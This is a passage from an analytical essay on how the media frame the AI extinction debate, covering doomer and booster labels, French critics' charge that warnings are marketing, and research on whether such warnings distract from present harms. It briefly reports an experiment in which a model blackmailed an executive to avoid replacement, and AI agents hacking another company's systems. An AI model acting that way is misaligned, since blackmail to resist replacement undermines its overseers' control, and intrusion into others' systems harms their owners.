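*Partisans* changes the other side as well. A "booster" is an enthusiastic promoter, often one who exaggerates, so the English headline mocks both sides a little. *Partisans* just means supporters, so the French headline sets people who spread alarm against supporters, and readers have to infer that they support AI. It also suggests that the first group is against AI. Yet in the summary under the headline, the person warning that AI could wipe out humanity is Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, sells it. Jensen Huang, head of the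 chipmaker Nvidia, calls the warning "nonsense" in the English version, but in the French he "balaie ces craintes" (brushes aside these fears), which makes Amodei's warning sound more like an emotion than a claim.

Other translators chose different labels. The web address of the Turkish version has "felaketciler", close to *catastrophistes*, and calls the other side supporters of speed. This pair keeps the scale of the threat and comes closer to the practical disagreement. The Portuguese address has "ceticos vs entusiastas", or sceptics against enthusiasts. This is misleading because AI sceptics often doubt that AI will become very powerful, whereas Amodei warns about it because he expects that it will.

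The French version appeared less than three minutes after the English one. Translators may have prepared it in advance, or software may have produced it, so its wording is weak evidence of what Euronews' French editors think of Amodei, though French readers saw the headline in either case.

### Six people in two camps

Sorting six well-known figures shows how often the two-camp account is wrong to assume that people who fear catastrophe want to slow AI down and that the people building it do not share the fear.

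| Person | Has warned of catastrophe? | Wants development to slow? | Builds advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | In 2023, opposed scaling up until scientists knew whether they could control the systems | Not since leaving Google |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, he wants nobody to build superintelligence | No |
| Sam Altman | Yes, signed the extinction statement | No, he was racing ahead in 2023 | Runs OpenAI |
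| Elon Musk | Yes, signed the pause letter | Asked for six months in 2023 | Runs companies in the AI race |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Reportedly, if his competitors do too | Runs Anthropic |
| Yann LeCun | No | No | Led AI research at Meta in 2023 |

LeCun is the easiest to place in one of the two camps. *Les imaginaires de l'IA* (Cabantous and Meziani, 2025), a paper from the business school ESCP, uses his hope for a new Renaissance as an example of "techno-optimiste" belief. Hinton belongs in the other camp, although "doomer" overstates his view, since he has put the chance of a good outcome at about half.

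Yudkowsky is a doomer, but he isn't a pessimist about technology. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a book review for Lawfare, quotes him as hoping for "perfect health, immortality" and a future richer than one with mansions and robotic servants for everyone, which would fit in Andreessen's manifesto. A few months before he briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, Emmett Shear called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except trying to build human-level AI, in a post quoted by Dazed (2023).

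Altman belongs in both camps. In November 2023, journalists presented his dismissal as an attack by people who feared extinction, and in 2024 he promised that superintelligence would bring what Cabantous and Meziani translate as "triomphes stupéfiants" (astounding triumphs), such as restoring the climate and founding a space colony. But he had also signed the extinction statement, and according to Farrell, he thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize.

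Musk's position varies with the date and the source. He was the most prominent signatory of the pause letter in March 2023 and one of Piquard's messianic entrepreneurs in June. The Irish Times opinion piece *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) compared his ideas with those of Nick Land, an English philosopher often seen as an intellectual founder of accelerationism. Land is also hard to place. Andreessen borrowed the term "techno-capital machine" from him, yet in 2026 Land shared on social media an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for never building superintelligence. Land may not agree with the argument, but his sharing it doesn't fit well with the idea of a war between two camps.

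Amodei is the hardest to place in either camp. Yampolskiy understands him to have said publicly that he would slow down if his competitors did the same, and a position that depends on what others do doesn't fit "for or against". Critics may doubt that he means it, but calling him an *alarmiste* prejudges his honesty.

The division into two camps fits LeCun because his views on the chance of catastrophe, the possible benefits and the right policy all put him in the same camp. Most of the others treat these as separate questions.

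### The people outside both camps

The two-camp account leaves out the many critics of AI who are concerned about harm it already does. In May 2024 La Croix published *Intelligence artificielle*, an opinion piece by a philosopher, a mathematician and a journalist. Besnier, Besse and Duquesne complained that the debate was always about machines taking control "pour les uns" (for some) and AI saving humanity "pour les autres" (for others). They thought this distracted people from "dangers plus insidieux" (more insidious dangers). Algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care can make mistakes and discriminate, and the three writers said the new European law on AI did not require such systems to be checked for compliance before deployment. They also worried about pollution from data centres, and about people starting to think like machines because they constantly have to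 deal with them.

Chaix and colleagues gave the example of Pulse, a program designed to sharpen blurred photographs, which in 2020 turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Its developers had not intended this, but they had generated realistic faces with another system, which had learned from images in which white men were over-represented. People can object to this result without being doomers or accelerationists, and neither faster development nor a six-month pause would correct it. Prospect made a similar complaint about the coverage of OpenAI, arguing that if concerns about justice and representation guided the conversation, more attention would go to the people whom AI systems include and exclude.

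Cabantous and Meziani objected that people often present AI "de manière binaire", as either a threat to humanity or a miracle cure, and that the media spread this simplification. Their example was a Financial Times podcast with episodes on "doomers" and "utopians", which they translated as "pessimistes" and "utopistes". They quoted both Bengio's fears and LeCun's hopes from the episode called "The Doomers", so the programme was less divided than its titles suggested. They also found similar religious imagery on both sides. The pessimists talk about demons and the apocalypse, while the optimists promise salvation, a new Eden and sometimes immortality.

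The paper's examples come mostly from English-language media, and it doesn't count articles, so it can't establish how often French journalists present the debate this way. The shared imagery doesn't settle who is right either, since someone can describe a real danger in biblical language. The La Croix piece shows that public debate neglects discrimination and pollution, but it dismisses machine takeover as science fiction without examining the argument for it. Its writers wanted such myths to stay in the cinema, but at least one part of the plot, AI agents breaking into other people's systems, happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

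### When two labels are useful

The two labels describe a real disagreement. LeCun dismisses the risk of extinction, while Hinton takes it seriously and Yudkowsky expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. These views lead to opposite policies, and a headline has room for only a few words. Some people, including Andreessen and Shear, chose the labels themselves. An article about extinction can also leave out biased hiring software without misleading anyone. The labels become a problem when journalists present the dispute over extinction as the whole debate about AI, or use the labels to predict what a person wants done.

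A longer article can avoid this by including more groups. Eleven days after the Euronews guide, the American broadcaster NPR published its own, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), which rejected the picture of two opposing sides in favour of "a range of competing voices and ideologies". The people pictured above it included Hinton and Amodei, but also the populist Steve Bannon and Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who criticises both camps.

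A writer can also describe what one person thinks. In May 2026 the French review Le Grand Continent published a translated interview with Yampolskiy and a commentary. The introduction to *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (Storchan, 2026) calls him one of the cybersecurity researchers "dont le diagnostic est le plus alarmant" (whose diagnosis is the most alarming). *Alarmant* describes the diagnosis, whereas *alarmiste* would have described the man. Storchan then says Yampolskiy wants to stop short of superintelligence and cooperate with China on safety, even if that means accepting the Communist Party's control over the Chinese people.

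The commentary also helps readers judge Yampolskiy's evidence. Storchan explained that the model in an Anthropic experiment blackmailed an executive in 96% of tests to avoid being replaced, but that the company was fictional and the researchers had deliberately left the model few ethical options. When an interviewer quoted odds from the betting site Kalshi on when OpenAI would reach AGI, Storchan pointed out that Kalshi sponsored the podcast. The commentary also includes Yampolskiy's admission that his examples of why an AI might kill everyone, such as cooling the planet to compute more efficiently, rested on nothing and served only to illustrate its indifference to people.

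Descriptions can still be wrong. Storchan distinguished *sûreté*, protecting people from a model's dangerous behaviour, from *sécurité*, protecting models from attack and misuse, and then put Yampolskiy in the *sécurité* group. But most of the interview is about a system that destroys humanity without anyone misusing it, which is a matter of *sûreté* by those definitions. Readers can spot the mistake because they have both the definitions and the interview, whereas a headline that calls him an *alarmiste* would give them nothing to check.

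## The charge that warnings of catastrophe serve the AI industry

Some French critics put people who fear AI on the same side as people who build and sell it, rather than in two opposing camps, and call them all "prophètes". A *prophète de malheur* predicts only misfortune, whereas a "prophète de l'IA" may predict salvation or extinction, and critics who use the latter phrase think predictions of both kinds promote AI.

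### Prévost's prophets

The journalist Thibault Prévost, who called Coxon's statement a "prophétie apocalyptique" in 2026, had already made this case in his book *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024), whose subtitle asks why Silicon Valley "nous vend l'apocalypse" (sells us the apocalypse). The publisher's summary begins in 2023, when the people who had developed generative AI, and made money from it, announced that it could wipe out humanity and called for a moratorium on research. Companies don't normally advertise that a product may kill the customer, so either the threat was real or the announcement was an extreme form of marketing.

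Prévost thinks the warnings were marketing. According to the French blurb of Prévost's book, AI start-ups "vendent désormais aux investisseurs l'imminence de la fin des temps" (now sell investors the imminent end of time). The pitch can work because an AI so intelligent that it was almost divine would be "capable de nous sauver comme de nous anéantir" (able to save us or annihilate us), so an investor who believes it could annihilate us has a reason to pay for its power to save us.

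The publisher also describes the "techno-oligarchs" as child kings who play the messiah to keep the public in awe and stay in control of the technology. If they alone understand the danger, everyone else has to rely on them to manage it. Prévost denies that AI can end the world. He thinks it threatens civil society and freedom instead, and he blames a mixture of authoritarianism and capitalism.

The first step treats two groups as one. Altman, whose company had made ChatGPT, didn't sign the pause letter. He signed only the later extinction statement, which didn't ask for a moratorium. Musk is a better example, since he helped found OpenAI and signed the letter, but he had left the company years before ChatGPT. The last step also needs its own argument, because a marketing motive could explain why a company would announce a nonexistent danger without showing that the danger is nonexistent.

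In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, the philosopher Anne Alombert made a milder version of the argument, without accusing anyone of lying. She traced the idea of superintelligence to Ray Kurzweil, a Google engineering director who has written about "spiritual machines" since the 1990s, and found the same "mythologie" in the pause letter. She argued that Kurzweil's hopes and the signatories' fears both treat software as an independent mind, which serves Californian companies. She took this criticism from two earlier French philosophers. In 1958 Gilbert Simondon attacked the "mythical representation of the robot" as a double of man with a soul of its own. In a 1980 lecture, Georges Canguilhem said that expressions such as "artificial intelligence" had become propaganda that hid "la présence de décideurs derrière l'anonymat de la machine" (the presence of decision-makers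 behind the anonymity of the machine).

Alombert did not deny that digital technology is dangerous, but she thought people had posed the problem badly. She worried that people who let a chatbot write for them would lose the ability to express themselves, that culture would become uniform, and that false information would spread on an industrial scale. She blamed near-monopolies and their business models for this. Her point about decision-makers is a good one, but people who warn of extinction can accept it, and Coxon's complaint was itself about decisions that two companies had made.

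### The charge in autumn 2026

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems behave as people intend, then gave his own estimate that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Days later, Amodei published an essay calling for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing development and for more outside observers. He wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen (2026) listed these events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, an article for the technology site VentureBeat, and said he was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

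NVO, the magazine of the CGT, one of France's largest trade unions, responded on 1 October with *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026). The title means "Why AI won't kill us all within 10 years", and an addition in brackets says the article will also explain why technology bosses want to frighten us. The writer, Clément Pouré, called the extinction theory a "croyance" (belief) that lets the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence how governments regulate them.

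Pouré also overstated the case by describing this belief as "réfutée inlassablement par la recherche" (tirelessly refuted by research). Research can't refute a forecast about the next ten years before they have passed, although it can refute a particular account of how a disaster would happen. The 2023 survey also showed that many machine-learning researchers take the risk seriously.

Three weeks later, Benoit added a financial claim to the charge in his article for Blast, a reader-funded site founded by the investigative journalist Denis Robert. Benoit called existential risk "volontairement flou" (deliberately vague). He wrote that it attracts investors' money, allows the AI giants to write the rules and makes people forget "les dégâts bien réels" (the very real damage), by which he meant energy use and threatened jobs.

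The claim about rules is plausible. A company that persuades ministers that the main danger lies in future systems, which few outsiders understand, makes itself a natural adviser on the law. The resulting law may then cover those systems but not the ones the company already sells. The claim about jobs is less convincing, because Hinton and the signatories of the pause letter had raised that worry themselves, though they said much less about energy.

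Other critics applied the word "apocalypse" to different dangers. In *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, an opinion piece for the French site Synth, Fourquet and Cattan (2026) warned that the real dangers were to democracy, and that people's souls were being "servies sur un plateau" (served on a platter). They could argue that these dangers matter more than extinction without showing that anyone profits from talk of it.

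The charge also appears outside France. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in the American publication The Intercept, Lennard (2026) complained that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and "AI war machines" while executives get rich. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, a commentary for Fortune, Serazio (2026) argued that a warning of extinction can also serve as an advertisement for the technology's extraordinary power.

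### Prophecy and critique

Before ChatGPT existed, the French sociologists Crépel and Cardon (2022) had drawn the underlying distinction between "prophétie" and "critique" in *Robots vs algorithmes*. They studied 29,342 English-language articles about AI and algorithms that 27 American and 20 British general news sources published from 2015 to 2019, so their figures can't show how French journalists write.

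Most of this coverage was not hostile. The researchers labelled 2,000 headlines by hand and used them to train software to recognise headlines that criticised a computing system. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, while "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. The software found 2,091 critical articles, about 7% of the total. Crépel and Cardon then mapped which terms occurred in the same sentences and found 23 clusters. The largest, with 22% of the critical articles, was about web algorithms such as Facebook's news feed. The second largest, with 18%, was about the future of AI, including machines that might surpass or exterminate humanity. The two lay at opposite ends of the map.

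The sociologists divided the map into two halves and compared the vocabulary.

| | "Robots" (prophecy) | "Algorithms" (critique) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critical articles | 53% | 47% |
| What causes harm | Autonomous machines, often still in development | Search engines, news feeds, facial recognition and other systems in use |
| Who suffers | Humans in general | Particular groups, such as women, children or black patients |
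| Typical verbs | Destroy, enslave, replace | Censor, spy, discriminate |
| What is at stake | Extinction, loss of control, lost jobs | Bias, privacy, false information |

Articles in the robot half also discussed a more distant future, often "the next 50 years" or "the next century". Crépel and Cardon compared the arrival of autonomous AI to the Second Coming of Christ, which is always imminent and never has a stable date. They thought presenting all humans as the victims dramatised the threat and invited everyone to react with the same fear.

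Crépel and Cardon used "prophecy" to describe a way of writing about machines, not to identify who profits from it. They also called prophecy and critique partly interdependent. The robot half of the coverage they studied included job automation and self-driving cars, so it was much broader than warnings of extinction. They did not claim that the articles they studied were representative.

The warnings of September 2026 fit the distinction less well. Coxon named two companies and said things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Amodei gave the internet 6 to 12 months. The victims are still humans in general, but the systems belong to identifiable companies and the dates are close enough to check. A journalist can therefore investigate some of these warnings as others investigated Facebook's news feed.

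### Why a profitable warning can be true

Benoit, Prévost and Pouré claim that some people who warn about AI benefit from doing so, that their warnings are false, and that the warnings distract the public from other harms. These claims need different evidence.

The claim about profit is true of only some of the people who warn of catastrophe. Amodei and Altman run companies whose value depends on how powerful people think AI will become. But Hinton gave up a senior job before he spoke freely, and Coxon resigned from his. French groups such as Pause IA and the non-profit Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA have no models to sell, and Pause IA's call for a pause is unlikely to be an advertisement for other organisations' models.

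It is also unclear how much investment the fear brings in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from 2025, offers a simpler explanation for why investment and fear rose together. ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, faster development followed, and this made more people worry about catastrophe. If so, the investment helped cause the fear. Investors may have welcomed the fear once it existed, but the timing alone doesn't show that it led them to invest.

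A warning may be correct even when the person giving it clearly profits. A company that sells flood insurance has an interest in talking about floods, but floods do happen. Its interest is a good reason to check the rainfall records instead of taking its word. Similarly, readers can discount Amodei's assurances but still examine his reasons and ask whether people without his interests have reached similar conclusions.

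Many people who dismiss warnings of catastrophe also have a commercial interest in the question, and such an interest doesn't prove either side wrong. Jensen Huang, who dismissed Amodei's warning, heads a company that sells chips to AI developers, and LeCun was working for Meta when he accused the leaders of rival companies of fear-mongering.

Coxon responded in his statement to the suspicion that such warnings are marketing. In the French translation published by the website Contre Attaque, he wrote that the people who build AI "croient sincèrement" (sincerely believe) it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger confirmed this: "nous croyons vraiment" (we really do believe it). Sincere people can be wrong, and these two men can't speak for all their colleagues. But Coxon also said that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly, which is hard to read as advertising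 for them.

Some critics of the companies still accept the warning. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published by the Indian outlet Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) wrote that Amodei, Altman and Musk now backed calls to slow AI down, "perhaps for self-serving reasons". They added that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### Do the warnings distract people?

The claim about distraction is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from each country, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they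 couldn't choose them to fit the results.

Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. The second study asked instead how likely the outcomes were and, separately, how much they would matter. The third study asked all three questions.

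The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third, where the rise could have been due to chance. Even after reading about extinction, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

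One result gives the critics some support. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051 against 0.05). The larger third study found no such difference. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

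The experiments included no French participants, and they measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, not after years of coverage. They also tested readers rather than ministers, editors or research funders. So they weaken Benoit's claim that existential risk makes people forget real damage, but they provide little evidence against Pouré's claim that it influences regulation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

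*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also separates individual opinion from what institutions do. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. *Big bang, low bar* records that talk of extinction had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But a summit on one danger doesn't show that officials neglected another because of it. Showing that would require comparing budgets, parliamentary time or draft laws before and after the warnings.

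Crépel and Cardon's data allow a small test of the same idea for newspapers. From 2015 to 2019, the numbers of critical articles about web algorithms and about the future of AI both stayed fairly stable, so neither subject seems to have pushed out the other. But the data predate ChatGPT, and competition for space may have increased since.

Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 respondents, in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk had the least, across all demographic groups. This is awkward for campaigners such as Pause IA, who need public support. It doesn't refute the charge against the companies, because a company might be happy with a message that impresses investors without mobilising voters.

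### A radical outlet that believes the warning

French left-wing outlets disagree about whether talk of extinction is a capitalist trick. Blast filed Benoit's article under "Capitalisme" and "Technofascisme", and NVO belongs to the labour movement, but the radical-left website Contre Attaque accepted Coxon's warning the day after he resigned. Its article *Fin du monde : les IA sont déjà hors de contrôle* (2026) announced that AI systems were already out of control and that humanity's extinction lay in the hands of "une poignée d'oligarques de la tech" (a handful of tech oligarchs). It insisted that this was not the view of shadowy anti-technology groups, since thousands of researchers and developers shared it.

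Contre Attaque trusted the companies no more than Prévost did. When Hubinger added that he thought Anthropic was doing its best, Contre Attaque replied with a sarcastic "Rassurant" (reassuring) and objected to leaving billions of lives to billionaires and employees "qui se prennent pour des Dieux" (who think they are gods). Prévost also describes oligarchs who play the messiah, but he concludes that they are exaggerating what they have built, whereas Contre Attaque argues that nobody should let them build it.

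Some of the site's evidence is weaker than its headline. It reports a King's College London study in which AI systems ended up using nuclear weapons in 95% of armed conflicts, without saying that these conflicts were simulated. Its stronger evidence is a letter that more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories signed in the summer of 2026, asking the American government to restrain AI development, which is the work they are paid to do.

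The opposite view isn't confined to the left either. Serazio's account of extinction as a sales pitch appeared in Fortune, a business magazine, and has much in common with Pouré's article for the union magazine.
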